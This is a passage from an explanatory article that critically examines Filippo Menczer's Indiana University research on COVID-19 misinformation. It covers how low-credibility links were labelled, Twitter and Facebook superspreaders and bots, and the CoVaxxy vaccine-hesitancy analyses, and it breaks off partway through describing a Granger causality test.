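# Filippo Menczer's research on COVID-19 misinformation and the CoVaxxy dashboard

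## How Menczer's group identifies misinformation

Between 2020 and 2026, Filippo Menczer and his colleagues at Indiana University published a series of studies on COVID-19 misinformation in social media. They found that links to unreliable websites circulated widely on Twitter and Facebook, and that US states and counties whose Twitter users shared more vaccine misinformation tended to have lower vaccination rates. The number of people this misinformation dissuaded from vaccination is disputed, even within the group. In a preprint, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) estimated that antivaccine tweets caused about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021. The journal version, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026), gives about 14,000.

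Before any such estimate comes a choice about what to count as misinformation, and that choice moves the numbers a great deal.

### The group and the word "infodemic"

Menczer directs the Observatory on Social Media, the Indiana research centre behind most of this work. He trained in physics in Rome, then in computer science and cognitive science in San Diego, according to his Indiana University staff profile, *Filippo Menczer*. The Observatory started as a set of free online tools for tracing trends and memes (infoDOCKET, 2016). It later became a $6 million centre, half funded by the Knight Foundation, and Indiana University said at the time that the centre's database held over 100 billion public tweets.

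Four co-authors appear repeatedly in the group's work. Kai-Cheng Yang was first author of its early pandemic papers. Francesco Pierri, who also worked at the Politecnico di Milano, led the study of vaccine tweets from 2021 with Matthew DeVerna. John Bryden worked on that study, the comparison of Twitter with Facebook, and the estimate of refused vaccinations.

"Infodemic" joins "information" to "epidemic". The head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used it in Munich on 15 February 2020, when he said that the world was fighting an infodemic as well as a pandemic, as Al-Rakhami and Al-Amri (2020), in *Lies Kill, Facts Save*, recount. Menczer's group cites a *Lancet* article of the same year for the term and means by it the spread of misinformation about the virus. (A cousin of the word, "infodemiology", had served since 2002 as a name for research on health information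 online.)

### From a link to a label

The group uses software to sort posts by the links they contain, rather than reading millions of posts to judge whether each is true. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Yang, Pierri and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for English-language posts on Twitter and Facebook from January to October 2020. The researchers collected posts that contained "coronavirus", "COVID" or "sars" and extracted the web addresses. Many had been shortened by services such as Bitly, which hide the destination. The researchers identified the 49 shortening services that appeared at least 50 times in their data and sent a web request to each short address to find its destination. Several news outlets, including the *New York Times*, run their own shorteners, so skipping this step would have undercounted reliable sites as well as unreliable ones.

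They then compared the domain, which is the site's name without the specific page, against a list of 674 low-credibility domains. A post that links to a listed domain counts regardless of what else it says, so a tweet that links to a listed conspiracy site to mock it also counts.

The group measures prevalence, the number of original posts and reshares that link to listed sites. On Twitter, 245,620 original tweets and 653,415 retweets linked to these sites, for a prevalence of 899,035 within the 10% random sample of tweets that the group searched. Deleted posts do not appear in the data, so the group treats its totals as lower bounds. Prevalence also counts only acts of sharing, so a retweet adds one to the total regardless of how many people read it.

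The 674 domains came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation that reviews and rates news sites. Yang and colleagues took every site with a factual-reporting level of "Low" or "Very Low", added those in the categories "Questionable" and "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience", and left out any rated "Mostly Factual" or better. They did not use political leaning as a criterion. Two sites with a "Mixed" factual rating could end up on different lists, because a "Questionable" site with that rating stayed on the low-credibility list, while the comparison list of 20 more credible outlets was open to any site rated "Mixed" or better.

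For tweets about vaccines in 2021, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2022), in *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter*, used a broader list of sources. They started from Iffy+, a public list that is based mainly on the same Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and also had 674 entries. They then added sites rated by NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that scores news sites from 0 to 100 for trustworthiness. NewsGuard considers any site below 60 unreliable, but the group took only the 1,181 sites that scored 30 or less. The combined list had 1,718 sites.

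That total implies that only 137 sites were on both lists, a small overlap for two raters with much the same purpose, though the strict cut-off may explain some of the gap. The difference had little effect in practice, because over 86% of the low-credibility tweets linked to sites on Iffy+. The 1,044 sites that only NewsGuard supplied were mostly obscure. Adding them made the list less open, since NewsGuard's scores are proprietary and the group could not publish that part.

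Other researchers still work this way. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets*, by Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues (2025), used Media Bias/Fact Check to classify the links in a database of about 407 million tweets. *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2026) uses the same ratings.

### Why sites and not articles

The group has too many links to check each one by hand. The 2021 tweets, which it gathered for its CoVaxxy project, contained 8,160,838 different links. Al-Rakhami and Al-Amri paid ten students to judge tweets by hand, and each judged about 450 a day. At that pace, they would need roughly five years to check the links, working every day, and even longer if they read the articles, which take more time to check than tweets.

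The group has been fairly open about the price. Listed sites often publish accurate articles, and each link to one of those counts as low-credibility content. Credible outlets sometimes get things wrong, and those links do not count. Anything false that comes without a link is invisible: Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer (2020), in *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, warned that matching domains cannot catch misinformation in a tweet's own text, images or video. (The later estimate of refused vaccinations uses a classifier that labels tweets by their text.)

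The most damaging omission may be stories that are accurate but misleading. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users viewed it, and it drew over six times as many views as all the vaccine content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. The example comes from a *Science* paper by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, they concluded that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation.

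This does not translate directly into an error rate for the Indiana lists, because fact-checkers on Facebook flag individual items, and some of what they left unflagged may well have come from sites that Menczer's group would have counted. But the group's method would never count a link to the *Tribune* as low-credibility. This is a major limitation for studying what people saw online that turned them against the vaccine, though not for measuring how much traffic unreliable sites get.

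### Two small checks

Pierri and colleagues tested their labels on 50 randomly chosen low-credibility links. Two authors separately read each page and researched its claims, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. They coded a link as factual only if other sources corroborated every claim in the article, as unverified if the page was no longer accessible, and as misinformation otherwise. They classified 38 links as misinformation, seven as factual and four as unverified, and excluded one because it was a personal blog post. Six of the seven factual articles came from state propaganda outlets like RT and Sputnik, which slant their coverage through the stories they select.

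The authors infer from this that about 76% of articles from low-credibility sources contain false or misleading material. With only 50 links, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 63% to 86%. The coding rule also tends to raise the estimate, since a single uncorroborated claim was enough to classify an article as misinformation. Still, even the bottom of the interval is well above half, so it seems safe to say that most links to listed sites lead to false or misleading material.

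The check does not measure how much misinformation the list misses, because the authors drew no matching sample of links to unlisted sites or of tweets without links. The sample is also too small to show whether the error rate held steady over the year. If the 50 links were split between the first and second halves of the year, with about 25 in each, a difference in error rates of less than about 24 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

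Yang and colleagues treated YouTube separately because all its videos share one domain and a list of bad channels would have been, in their words, "huge and fluid". They relied on YouTube's own moderation, labelling a video suspicious if YouTube had removed it. They also labelled private videos suspicious, since an uploader can hide a video to escape sanctions. Of 16,669 videos shared on both Twitter and Facebook, 1,828 (11%) had become unavailable in one of these ways.

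To find out what the unavailable videos had contained, the researchers sampled about 3% of them, some at random and some for their popularity. They searched other videos and web pages for the missing titles, then looked for copies on BitChute, another video site. They traced 40 of the videos, and 90% of those contained misinformation.

That is 36 videos. Three per cent of 1,828 is about 55, so around 15 apparently left no trace. If all of those were harmless, the share drops to about 65%. A video that somebody bothered to copy to BitChute is also probably not a typical removed video. The check makes the proxy plausible but doesn't establish how accurate it is.

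Pierri and colleagues used the same proxy for 2021, and waited until March 2022 to look up the videos because, by one estimate, YouTube takes 41 days on average to remove a video that breaks its rules. They acknowledge that some videos are removed over copyright and that YouTube leaves up others it should remove, so they treat the counts as approximate lower bounds. Because the proxy depends on YouTube's decisions, a change in its policy could change the counts even if what people shared stayed the same.

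### From 1% to 70%

Yang and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that earlier studies had estimated the prevalence of COVID-19 misinformation at 1% to 70%. Estimates can differ this much even if every study counted correctly.

The group's own first estimate, in 2020, was among the lowest. Among tweets that carried either of two general hashtags and a link to a site outside social media, 0.89% linked to low-credibility sources. That estimate used a different list of 570 sites, merged from four earlier academic studies. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Goes Viral*, instead read 673 tweets with at least five retweets each and checked the claims against health agencies, journals and prominent news outlets. After setting aside jokes, they found that 24.8% of the tweets contained claims that those references clearly refuted, and another 17.4% contained unverifiable claims.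 *Interdisciplinary Approach to Identify and Characterize COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*, a Philippine study that also coded tweets by hand, classified 6.8% as misinformation.

The highest estimate is from Al-Rakhami and Al-Amri, whose annotators labelled 287,534 of about 409,000 tweets "non-credible", or 70%. Their definition covered unconfirmed claims as well as false ones, and the tweets date from January to April 2020, when much of what people said about the virus was unconfirmed. Applying that broader definition to Kouzy and colleagues' sample would raise their figure from about 25% to about 42%. *Understanding How and by Whom COVID-19 Misinformation is Spread on Social Media* attributes a different 70% figure to a study by Cinelli and colleagues. In that study, the figure is a ratio of 70 posts from suspicious sources to every 100 from trusted ones, which means 41% of the combined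 posts came from suspicious sources.

Even within one data set, headlines could correctly report different shares of low-credibility content, depending on the denominator. In the 2021 collection, about 1.5% of all vaccine tweets linked to low-credibility sites and about 7.8% to mainstream ones. Among only the tweets that linked to either kind of site, the low-credibility share was 16%.

Menczer's group responds by comparing levels of misinformation instead of estimating the absolute level. Following an argument by Gallotti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues hold that it is better to define one measure clearly and use it only to compare how misinformation varies over time or with other factors. Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022), in *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, drew this kind of conclusion by comparing COVID-19 posts with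 posts on other health topics.

The reasoning is sound when the error is constant. If a quarter of the links to listed sites lead to accurate articles in both March and July, the error doesn't distort a comparison between the two months. But comparisons can be distorted if the error changes, for example because false claims move from linked articles into screenshots, or because people on one platform post fewer links than people on the other. The two validation checks are too small to rule that out. The reply also doesn't help with questions that depend on the absolute amount of misinformation, such as how many people refused a vaccine.

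Comparisons over time also require a consistent measure, and the group has changed its own. Its figures of 0.89% for March 2020 and 1.5% for 2021 don't necessarily show a rise, because the first is based on 570 sites and a pool of tweets that all had links, while the second is based on 1,718 sites and every vaccine tweet in the collection.

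## Comparing Twitter with Facebook and finding who spread the links

In a 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues applied the group's comparative approach to Twitter and Facebook posts from January to October 2020. They asked which platform carried proportionally more low-credibility links, and whether many accounts spread those links or only a few. Their findings on who spread the links are firmer than their comparison of the platforms, because the two companies gave researchers access to very different data.

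### Two samples that do not match

The Twitter data came from a 10% random sample of public tweets and contained over 53 million tweets from about 12 million users. The Facebook data came from CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook owned, and contained over 37 million posts from about 140,000 public pages and groups. CrowdTangle covered every page or group with at least 100,000 followers or members, US public groups with at least 2,000 members, and smaller pages and groups that its users had asked it to add. It covered hardly any personal profiles.

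The Twitter data are a small sample of posts from all users, skewed towards people who tweet a lot, while the Facebook data come mostly from large public accounts. The researchers could also see who had retweeted a tweet, but CrowdTangle gave them only the total number of reshares for each Facebook post.

This makes the raw totals useless for comparison. There were 2.7 retweets for every original tweet with a low-credibility link, against 68 reshares for every such Facebook post. Facebook users were probably not 25 times as keen to share, since a page with 100,000 followers will get more reshares than a typical Twitter user. (Yang and colleagues also blame the 10% sample, but random sampling should thin out tweets and retweets about equally and leave their ratio alone.)

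### Which platform had more

To get around this, the researchers compared low-credibility links with links to a set of "high-credibility" sites on the same platform. If the Facebook sample inflates both counts by the same factor, the factor cancels out.

| | Low-credibility | High-credibility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 245,620 | 734,409 | 33% |
| Retweets | 653,415 | 2,184,050 | 30% |
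| **Twitter total** | 899,035 | 2,918,459 | 31% |
| Original Facebook posts | 303,119 | 1,194,634 | 25% |
| Reshares | 20,462,035 | 98,415,973 | 21% |
| **Facebook total** | 20,765,154 | 99,610,607 | 21% |

The paper gives 32% for Twitter and 21% for Facebook, because it averages the daily ratios instead of dividing the totals.

The Twitter figure means there were 31 low-credibility links for every 100 links to the chosen high-credibility sites. The figures don't measure the share of COVID-19 posts that were misinformation. Most tweets linked to neither kind of site, and the 899,035 matched tweets are only 1.7% of the 53 million.

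The ratio also depends on which sites the researchers chose. The high-credibility list has 20 news outlets plus the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization. The group wanted popular outlets from across the US political spectrum, so it included Reuters, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, but also Fox News, the *New York Post*, the Daily Caller, The Blaze and the Daily Wire. The list's length probably matters more than the inclusion of the last few outlets, which some readers will object to. The researchers compared only 22 high-credibility sites with 674 low-credibility ones, leaving out the BBC, the *Guardian* and every local newspaper. A longer high-credibility list would have lowered both percentages, but not necessarily by the same amount.

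Yang and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have been more effective than Twitter at combating misinformation, while warning that sampling biases affect the comparison. Established news organisations tend to have very large pages, so a sample of large pages may favour them and make Facebook look better. But researchers who monitor unreliable pages may have asked CrowdTangle to add them, which would make Facebook look worse. Because the net effect is unknown, the gap between 31% and 21% is weak evidence about the two companies' moderation.

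Changes over time are safer to interpret because they compare each platform with itself. The daily counts of low-credibility links on the two platforms were closely correlated (0.87), rising steeply in March 2020 and declining towards summer. The ratio of low- to high-credibility links stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the surge in misinformation mostly followed public attention to the pandemic, and that its decline wasn't mainly due to moderation.

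The two platforms differed more in which sites were popular. When the researchers ranked low-credibility sites by prevalence on each platform, the rankings correlated at only 0.57. Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit, both right-wing US sites, were popular on both platforms, but other low-credibility sites generally each got far fewer links than the credible outlets. Low-credibility sites collectively outranked every high-credibility site, though this compares the combined total for hundreds of sites with the totals for individual ones.

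### COVID-19 and other health topics

Broniatowski and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 attracted an unusual amount of misinformation, which the findings above do not establish. They compared posts about COVID-19 from 8 March to 1 May 2020 with posts about other health topics on the same dates in 2019, about 325 million posts in all. On Twitter, the proportion of rated links that led to "not credible" sites was 0.37 times the 2019 proportion for other health topics. The ratio was 0.37 for Facebook groups and 0.41 for Facebook pages.

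This is compatible with the surge that Menczer's group measured. The number of low-credibility links can rise steeply while their proportion stays low, if people post even more links to newspapers and health agencies. Broniatowski and colleagues also found that, on Twitter and Facebook pages, posts linking to government and academic sites got the most shares on average. In the table above, high-credibility links drew about 3.0 retweets per tweet and 82 reshares per Facebook post, slightly more than low-credibility links did.

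Their comparison is also limited because only 47% of the links went to sites with a credibility rating. It covers different topics in different years, so new moderation policies could explain some of the difference. It ends in May 2020, well before any vaccine was available.

Broniatowski and colleagues had people read 3,000 of the posts. About 5% of those that linked to "more credible" sites contained misinformation. Posts that linked to "not credible" sites were 3.67 times as likely to contain it, which works out at about 20%. Their preprint, *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19* (2020), puts the figure at under 25%. This looks hard to reconcile with the Indiana group's own check, in which Pierri and colleagues got 76% from 50 links.

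The main reason is probably that the two teams put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Broniatowski and colleagues counted a post only if it contained egregious falsehoods, conspiracy theories or misleading use of data about COVID-19, and coded anything else as acceptable. Pierri and colleagues needed only one uncorroborated claim. Their links also dated from 2021 and concerned vaccines. The low-credibility counts are therefore a much worse measure of outright falsehoods alone than of falsehoods and slanted or unsupported claims together.

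### Measuring concentration

Whoever is right about the error rate, somebody had to post the links. To find out whether a site owed its reach to many accounts or a few, Yang and colleagues calculated a concentration score for each low-credibility site:

C = 1 + (P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … + P_N log P_N) / log N

Here N is the number of accounts that posted links to the site, and each P is one account's share of the total. The sum in brackets is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across accounts, and log N is the maximum entropy. The score is therefore one minus the normalised entropy. It is 0 if every account contributes equally and 1 if a single account contributes everything.

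Suppose four accounts post links to a site, and people retweet those posts 100 times in total. If each account gets 25 retweets, the entropy is at its maximum and C is 0. If one account gets 85 and the others get 5 each, the normalised entropy is 0.42 and C is 0.58. If one account gets all 100, C is 1.

The researchers calculated the score twice for each site, first from the number of original posts by each account and then from the number of reshares each account received. On both platforms, reshares were significantly more concentrated than posts. Many accounts posted the links, but people mostly reshared them from a small group of accounts, which Yang and colleagues call superspreaders.

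They did not report the same scores for credible sites. Attention on social media is usually very uneven, so this result alone doesn't establish that misinformation depends more on a few accounts than ordinary news does.

### Verified accounts

In 2020, both platforms gave a badge to accounts whose identity they had confirmed. These verified accounts made up 1.9% of the accounts that originated low-credibility links on Twitter and 4.5% on Facebook, but their posts drew almost 40% of the retweets and almost 70% of the reshares.

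The Facebook figure needs care because, compared with a sample of all Facebook users, a sample of large pages will contain more verified accounts and more of the reshares will go to them. This problem affects the Twitter figure less.

Superspreaders were not generally verified, however. When Yang and colleagues identified the most reshared account for each low-credibility site, only 19% of these accounts on Twitter and 21% on Facebook were verified. This result is consistent with the totals because it gives every site equal weight, however obscure, while the totals mostly reflect big sites such as Breitbart.

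Among the 23 sites that ranked in the top 50 on both platforms, the top spreader was usually the site's own official account. This was true for 16 of the 21 sites that had an official Twitter account and 18 of the 23 on Facebook. Most of these official accounts were verified. The Gateway Pundit's Twitter account drew about 20% of the retweets of links to its site, and the rest went to 10,410 other users. On Facebook, its official page drew 68% of the reshares, although 2,821 pages and groups had posted its links.

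Because the publishers promoted their own articles, much of the traffic passed through accounts that Twitter and Facebook had verified. Reputable newspapers promote their own articles too.

### Coordination and bots

Yang and colleagues also looked for hidden manipulation, in the form of accounts that work together and accounts that software controls.

To detect coordination, they recorded how often each account linked to each low-credibility site, giving less weight to sites that many accounts shared. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of accounts, which is 1 if two accounts link to the same sites in the same proportions and 0 if they have no sites in common. On Twitter, they considered accounts with at least 10 tweets containing low-credibility links and connected pairs with a similarity above 0.99. On Facebook, the thresholds were five posts and 0.95. They chose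 these thresholds by manually inspecting the results.

They found clusters of connected accounts on both platforms. Most clusters shared links to right-leaning, US-centred sites, and many of the accounts mentioned President Trump or his slogans. One Facebook cluster consisted of pages for The Answer, a group of radio stations owned by the publicly traded Salem Media Group. Another included verified pages affiliated with the non-profit Media Research Center, some of which had millions of followers.

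This evidence only suggests coordination. The test doesn't account for when accounts post or what they write. As the paper describes the filters, two strangers who each tweeted ten Breitbart links and nothing else from the list would have a similarity of 1, even after popular sites were down-weighted. Yang and colleagues had warned in their first paper on the pandemic, from 2020, that popular sources might distort this kind of analysis. The Salem pages are clearly connected, but their common owner is public knowledge.

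Yang and colleagues identified likely bots with BotometerLite, the group's own tool, which scores each Twitter account from 0 to 1 based on its profile. They treated accounts above 0.5 as likely bots. For each low-credibility site, they compared the number of tweets by likely humans with the number by likely bots, and found that the human number grew roughly as the bot number to the power of 1.04. At that rate, a site with ten times as many bot tweets as another would have about eleven times as many human tweets, instead of the ten times expected if the two grew in proportion. They interpret this as weak amplification by bots.

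They conclude that the infodemic was "an overt, rather than a covert, phenomenon". Well-known accounts spread much of it under their own names, and even the apparent coordination involved many pages that established organisations ran openly.

This seems broadly right for Twitter, but the evidence for Facebook is much weaker because no comparable bot detector existed and the researchers could not see who reshared posts. The data from both platforms are also biased in favour of this conclusion because they omit many deleted posts. Platforms try to remove fake accounts, so covert activity is more likely to be missing than posts by Breitbart.

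### Vaccine tweets in 2021

Pierri and colleagues revisited these questions using 294 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which the CoVaxxy project collected between 4 January and 31 December 2021, the year of the vaccine rollout. The daily number of tweets with low-credibility links rose over the year while the number with mainstream links fell, and both trends were statistically significant. Because they used the same lists and keywords all year, this is a fairer comparison over time than one between the group's separate papers.

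Low-credibility links also depended more on retweeting. On a median day, retweets made up 89% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sites and 68% of those that linked to mainstream ones. The 2020 Twitter data showed almost no gap (73% and 75%), though that comparison used only 22 popular sites, while the 2021 one used over 2,700.

Pierri and colleagues report that Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accounted for about 18% of all tweets with low-credibility links. Its site appeared in around 0.30% of all vaccine tweets, comparable to Reuters and the *Washington Post* and nearly twice the CDC's share. Most other low-credibility sites were below 0.05%.

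Kennedy's own verified account was the biggest spreader. It drew 13.4% of all retweets of low-credibility vaccine links, about 3.5 times as many as the runner-up, the financial blog Zero Hedge. He had 416,200 followers in April 2022, while the organisation's unverified account had 109,800.

The paper's best-known finding is that about 800 verified "superspreaders" drew some 35% of the retweets of misinformation on an average day. This group includes all 828 verified accounts that posted low-credibility vaccine links, whether or not those posts spread. The median account in the group averaged about nine retweets per post, so many of the 828 were not superspreaders in any ordinary sense. Kennedy's account alone probably drew more than a third of the group's retweets, which would leave the other 827 with about a fifth of all misinformation retweets. The group's other results held up when the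 researchers removed his account. Of the 25 accounts with the most retweets, 11 were verified.

Pierri and colleagues supply the baseline that the study of Twitter and Facebook lacked. Verified accounts drew 43% of the retweets of vaccine tweets in general, compared with 34% for low-credibility links. But they made up 15% of the accounts that posted about vaccines and under 6% of those that posted low-credibility links. Relative to their numbers, their share of retweets was about twice as large for low-credibility links as for vaccine tweets in general.

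Pierri and colleagues suggest that money may be a motive, since low-credibility sites earn income from donations, advertising and merchandise, but they did not measure anyone's income.

Pierri and colleagues report that automated accounts were more likely to share low-credibility news, which appears to contradict the result from the 2020 data. The difference is statistically significant but small: the median daily bot score was 0.25 for tweets with low-credibility links and 0.22 for vaccine tweets overall. The two papers also measured different things, since the exponent of 1.04 describes how human and bot tweets vary together across low-credibility sites, without comparing them with other content. Bots can be slightly over-represented among the accounts that share low-credibility links and still contribute little to their spread.

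The group's first pandemic paper is consistent with this interpretation. In March 2020, likely bots were 12.1% of the users who shared low-credibility links and 11.7% of those who shared any link in the sample, and likely human accounts produced most of the volume. Pierri and colleagues found no notable trend in bot activity over 2021, so bots don't explain that year's rise either.

All of these results depend on the bot detector. To check it, Pierri and colleagues divided accounts into 40 groups by bot score and found a correlation of 0.93 between the score and the share of accounts in each group that Twitter had suspended by November 2022. The correlation is reassuring for groups of accounts, but averaging hides errors on individual accounts, and Twitter suspends people as well as bots.

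### What the badge means now

Twitter's rules in 2021 reserved verification for accounts that were "authentic, notable, and active". Its successor, X, sells the same blue checkmark to subscribers and says on its help pages that it does not review paying accounts against the old criteria. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, point out that the badge looks the same but now has a different meaning. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered the checkmark misleading (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X has appealed, but has also relabelled the accounts from "verified" to "premium" (BSS, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*).

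The findings for 2020 and 2021 still hold, because they describe accounts that Twitter had verified under its old rules. In 2021 the badge mostly identified people and organisations that were already prominent, which is a large part of why they drew so many retweets. Researchers can't update the findings by counting checkmarks on X today, because the badge now identifies people who pay. Samyn and Rossetti see the greatest danger in how X's algorithm treats these paying users. If payment increases reach, an obscure account could become a superspreader partly because it has a checkmark.

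Facebook's badge is changing too. Smith (2026) reports in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* that Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced a form of verification in July 2026 that uses selfies to confirm that a user is a real person. Researchers repeating the comparison would do better to identify prominent accounts by their followers or reshares than by any badge.

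## The CoVaxxy dashboard and the test against vaccination rates

Menczer's group built CoVaxxy to investigate whether vaccine misinformation discouraged people from getting vaccinated, which counting links cannot show. It consists of a large collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and a public dashboard that displays them alongside health data.

### Collecting the tweets

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2021) describe in *CoVaxxy* how they chose their search terms. They started with "covid" and "vaccine", collected matching tweets for three hours, and looked for other words that often appeared alongside those two. Two authors reviewed each candidate separately, and the team added it only if both judged it relevant. They did this six times between 15 December 2020 and 2 January 2021, at different times of day to include people in different places. They also combined some terms, so that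 "covid19 pfizer" matched only tweets containing both words. The final list had 76 entries. The least common terms matched few tweets, which suggests that a longer list would have added little.

Collection began on 4 January 2021. Two servers in different US states recorded the same stream so that the team would still have the data if one failed. Twitter's stream delivered every matching tweet unless the matches exceeded 1% of all public tweets, a limit that the project didn't reach in its first week. By 11 January the project had collected 4,768,204 tweets from 1,847,067 users. Daily volume fell from about 900,000 tweets to 400,000 after 6 January, probably because the storming of the US Capitol drew attention away from vaccines.

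The dashboard opened to the public on 23 February. Users could plot misinformation in each US state against vaccination or pandemic data, then hover over a state to see how both had changed over time. The health data came from the CDC and Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU researchers explore link between social media misinformation, trust in COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

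DeVerna and colleagues list several limitations. Twitter users don't represent the population, and their tweets don't represent public opinion. The collection is restricted to English, and Twitter's language detector can miss tweets by people who speak minority dialects or several languages. The team guesses where users are from what they write in the location field of their profiles. In the first week, over a million users had filled in that field, but the team's simple matching method placed only about 40,000 of them in a US state.

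When the dashboard launched, the Observatory on Social Media wrote in *CoVaxxy dashboard monitors vaccine misinformation and hesitancy* (2021) that the project "points to misinformation as a factor affecting COVID-19 vaccine adoption". A chart of 50 states can't establish that, since states with more misinformation also differ in politics, income and age. The group needed a statistical model to account for such differences, and later published one.

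### Repeating the work today

CoVaxxy stopped collecting tweets on 7 February 2023, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Covaxxy Raw Data*. The Observatory's *Archived Projects* page doesn't list CoVaxxy among the discontinued tools, but even if the dashboard is still online, it has no newer tweets to display.

A few months after collection ended, researchers lost access to the Twitter data the project relied on. In its *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023), the Observatory dates the loss to mid-2023 and concludes that this kind of research is "no longer possible on Twitter". Other projects had the same problem. Media Cloud announced in *Update to Tooling* (2023) that it had disabled its searches of X and Reddit. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the source of the group's Facebook data, so researchers can't repeat the comparison of the two platforms with the original tools.

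The loss also affects the tweets the group had already collected. Twitter's terms allowed the group to publish only the tweets' identification numbers, which other researchers had to submit to Twitter to retrieve the text. Without affordable access, researchers are left with mostly a list of numbers. The group has published its state and county averages and its code, so anyone can check the regressions described below. To check how the group located users or labelled links, researchers need the raw data, which they can still request from Indiana University.

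### The 2022 study

Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of the vaccine data in *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*. The 2023 *Economic Report of the President* cites the paper.

The researchers analyzed 55 million CoVaxxy tweets from 4 January to 25 March 2021. They used Carmen, a program that interprets the locations in Twitter profiles, to place about 1.67 million users in the 50 US states and 1.15 million of those in more than 1,300 counties. The located users had posted 11 million of the tweets.

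They calculated the percentage of each user's vaccine tweets that linked to a low-credibility site on the Iffy+ list, then averaged these percentages across all the users in a state or county. This gives every account equal weight, however much it tweets. If one person posts 200 vaccine tweets, half of them with low-credibility links, and nine neighbours post one tweet each with no such link, the area's score is 5%, although 48% of its tweets contain low-credibility links. The score therefore reflects how common it is for local users to share such links more than how much misinformation they post.

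The researchers compared this score with vaccine uptake and hesitancy. They measured uptake as daily vaccinations per million people in each state from 19 to 25 March, using CDC data. They measured hesitancy as the percentage of people who had not been vaccinated and would not "definitely or probably" accept a vaccine if offered one that day. The hesitancy data came from over 22 million responses to a voluntary daily survey of Facebook users, which Carnegie Mellon ran from January to March.

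Across the states, misinformation and vaccine uptake had a correlation of −0.49. States with more misinformation tended to vaccinate more slowly, but misinformation alone accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in uptake.

The researchers then used regression to adjust for Republican vote share, poverty, age, race and ethnicity, and COVID-19 deaths. The main results for states were:

| | Daily vaccinations per million | Hesitancy (percentage points) |
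|---|---|---|
| One percentage point more misinformation | −3,518 (p = 0.009) | +6.88 (p = 0.007) |
| Ten percentage points more Republican votes | −640 (p = 0.004) | +2.96 (p < 0.001) |

The first row looks dramatic partly because one percentage point is more than the gap between the states with the least and the most misinformation. Across that gap, the model predicts that uptake falls by about 20%. The estimate is also imprecise, as might be expected with 50 states and nine explanatory variables. The standard error in the preprint, *The impact of online misinformation on U.S. COVID-19 vaccinations*, implies a 95% interval of about −900 to −6,100 for the uptake figure.

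A more realistic difference in misinformation between two states is half a percentage point. In the model, that difference is associated with about 3.4 points more vaccine hesitancy, roughly the same as a 12-point increase in the Republican vote. Misinformation and Republican vote share together account for nearly 80% of the variation between states in hesitancy and nearly half in uptake.

The results changed little when the researchers used a logarithmic scale for misinformation or a much shorter list of keywords. This is good evidence that the association doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but these checks can't rule out a cause the model omits.

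### Democratic and Republican counties

States are large and varied, so the researchers repeated the hesitancy analysis with counties. They included only counties with at least 100 Twitter accounts located there and at least 100 survey responses, which left 548 of the roughly 3,100 US counties. Most of the excluded counties have small populations. The county analysis does not cover actual vaccinations.

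Counties with more misinformation again had more hesitancy, but the relationship was much steeper in counties with a Democratic majority. The preprint's coefficients imply that doubling the misinformation score is associated with about 3.0 percentage points more hesitancy in Democratic counties and 0.6 points more in Republican ones. Republican counties are more hesitant when misinformation is low, and the two groups converge at around 30% hesitancy as it rises. The model predicts a 67% increase in hesitancy rates in Democratic counties from the lowest to the highest level of misinformation.

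Pierri and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone in Republican counties who was open to persuasion against the vaccine may already have been persuaded, so additional misinformation had little effect.

Some of the steep slope in Democratic counties could be due to political differences among those counties. To compare the two groups, the researchers replaced each county's exact Republican vote share with a label for which party had the majority, so a county that voted 51% Democratic counts the same as one that voted 90% Democratic. The first probably has both more hesitancy and more misinformation, because the preprint's figures imply that the misinformation score rises by about 30% for every ten-point increase in the Republican vote. When the researchers kept the exact vote share and didn't split the counties by party, doubling the misinformation score was associated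 with only 0.7 points more hesitancy. That association is still statistically significant, but the claim that misinformation had its strongest effect on Democratic areas is much less secure than the claim that misinformation and hesitancy are associated.

### The Granger test

None of this shows which came first. People who already distrust vaccines may post more misinformation, in which case hesitancy would produce the links rather than result from them. The researchers acknowledged in the preprint that their data could not settle the direction. For the published version, they added a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another.

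They started with a model that predicts an area's hesitancy from its own recent past:

x(t, r) = a₁x(t−1, r) + … + aₙx(t−n, r) + ε(t, r)

Here x(t, r) is hesitancy on day t in region r, n is the number of past days in the model, and ε is the forecast error. The second model adds y, the area's misinformation score on the same past days:

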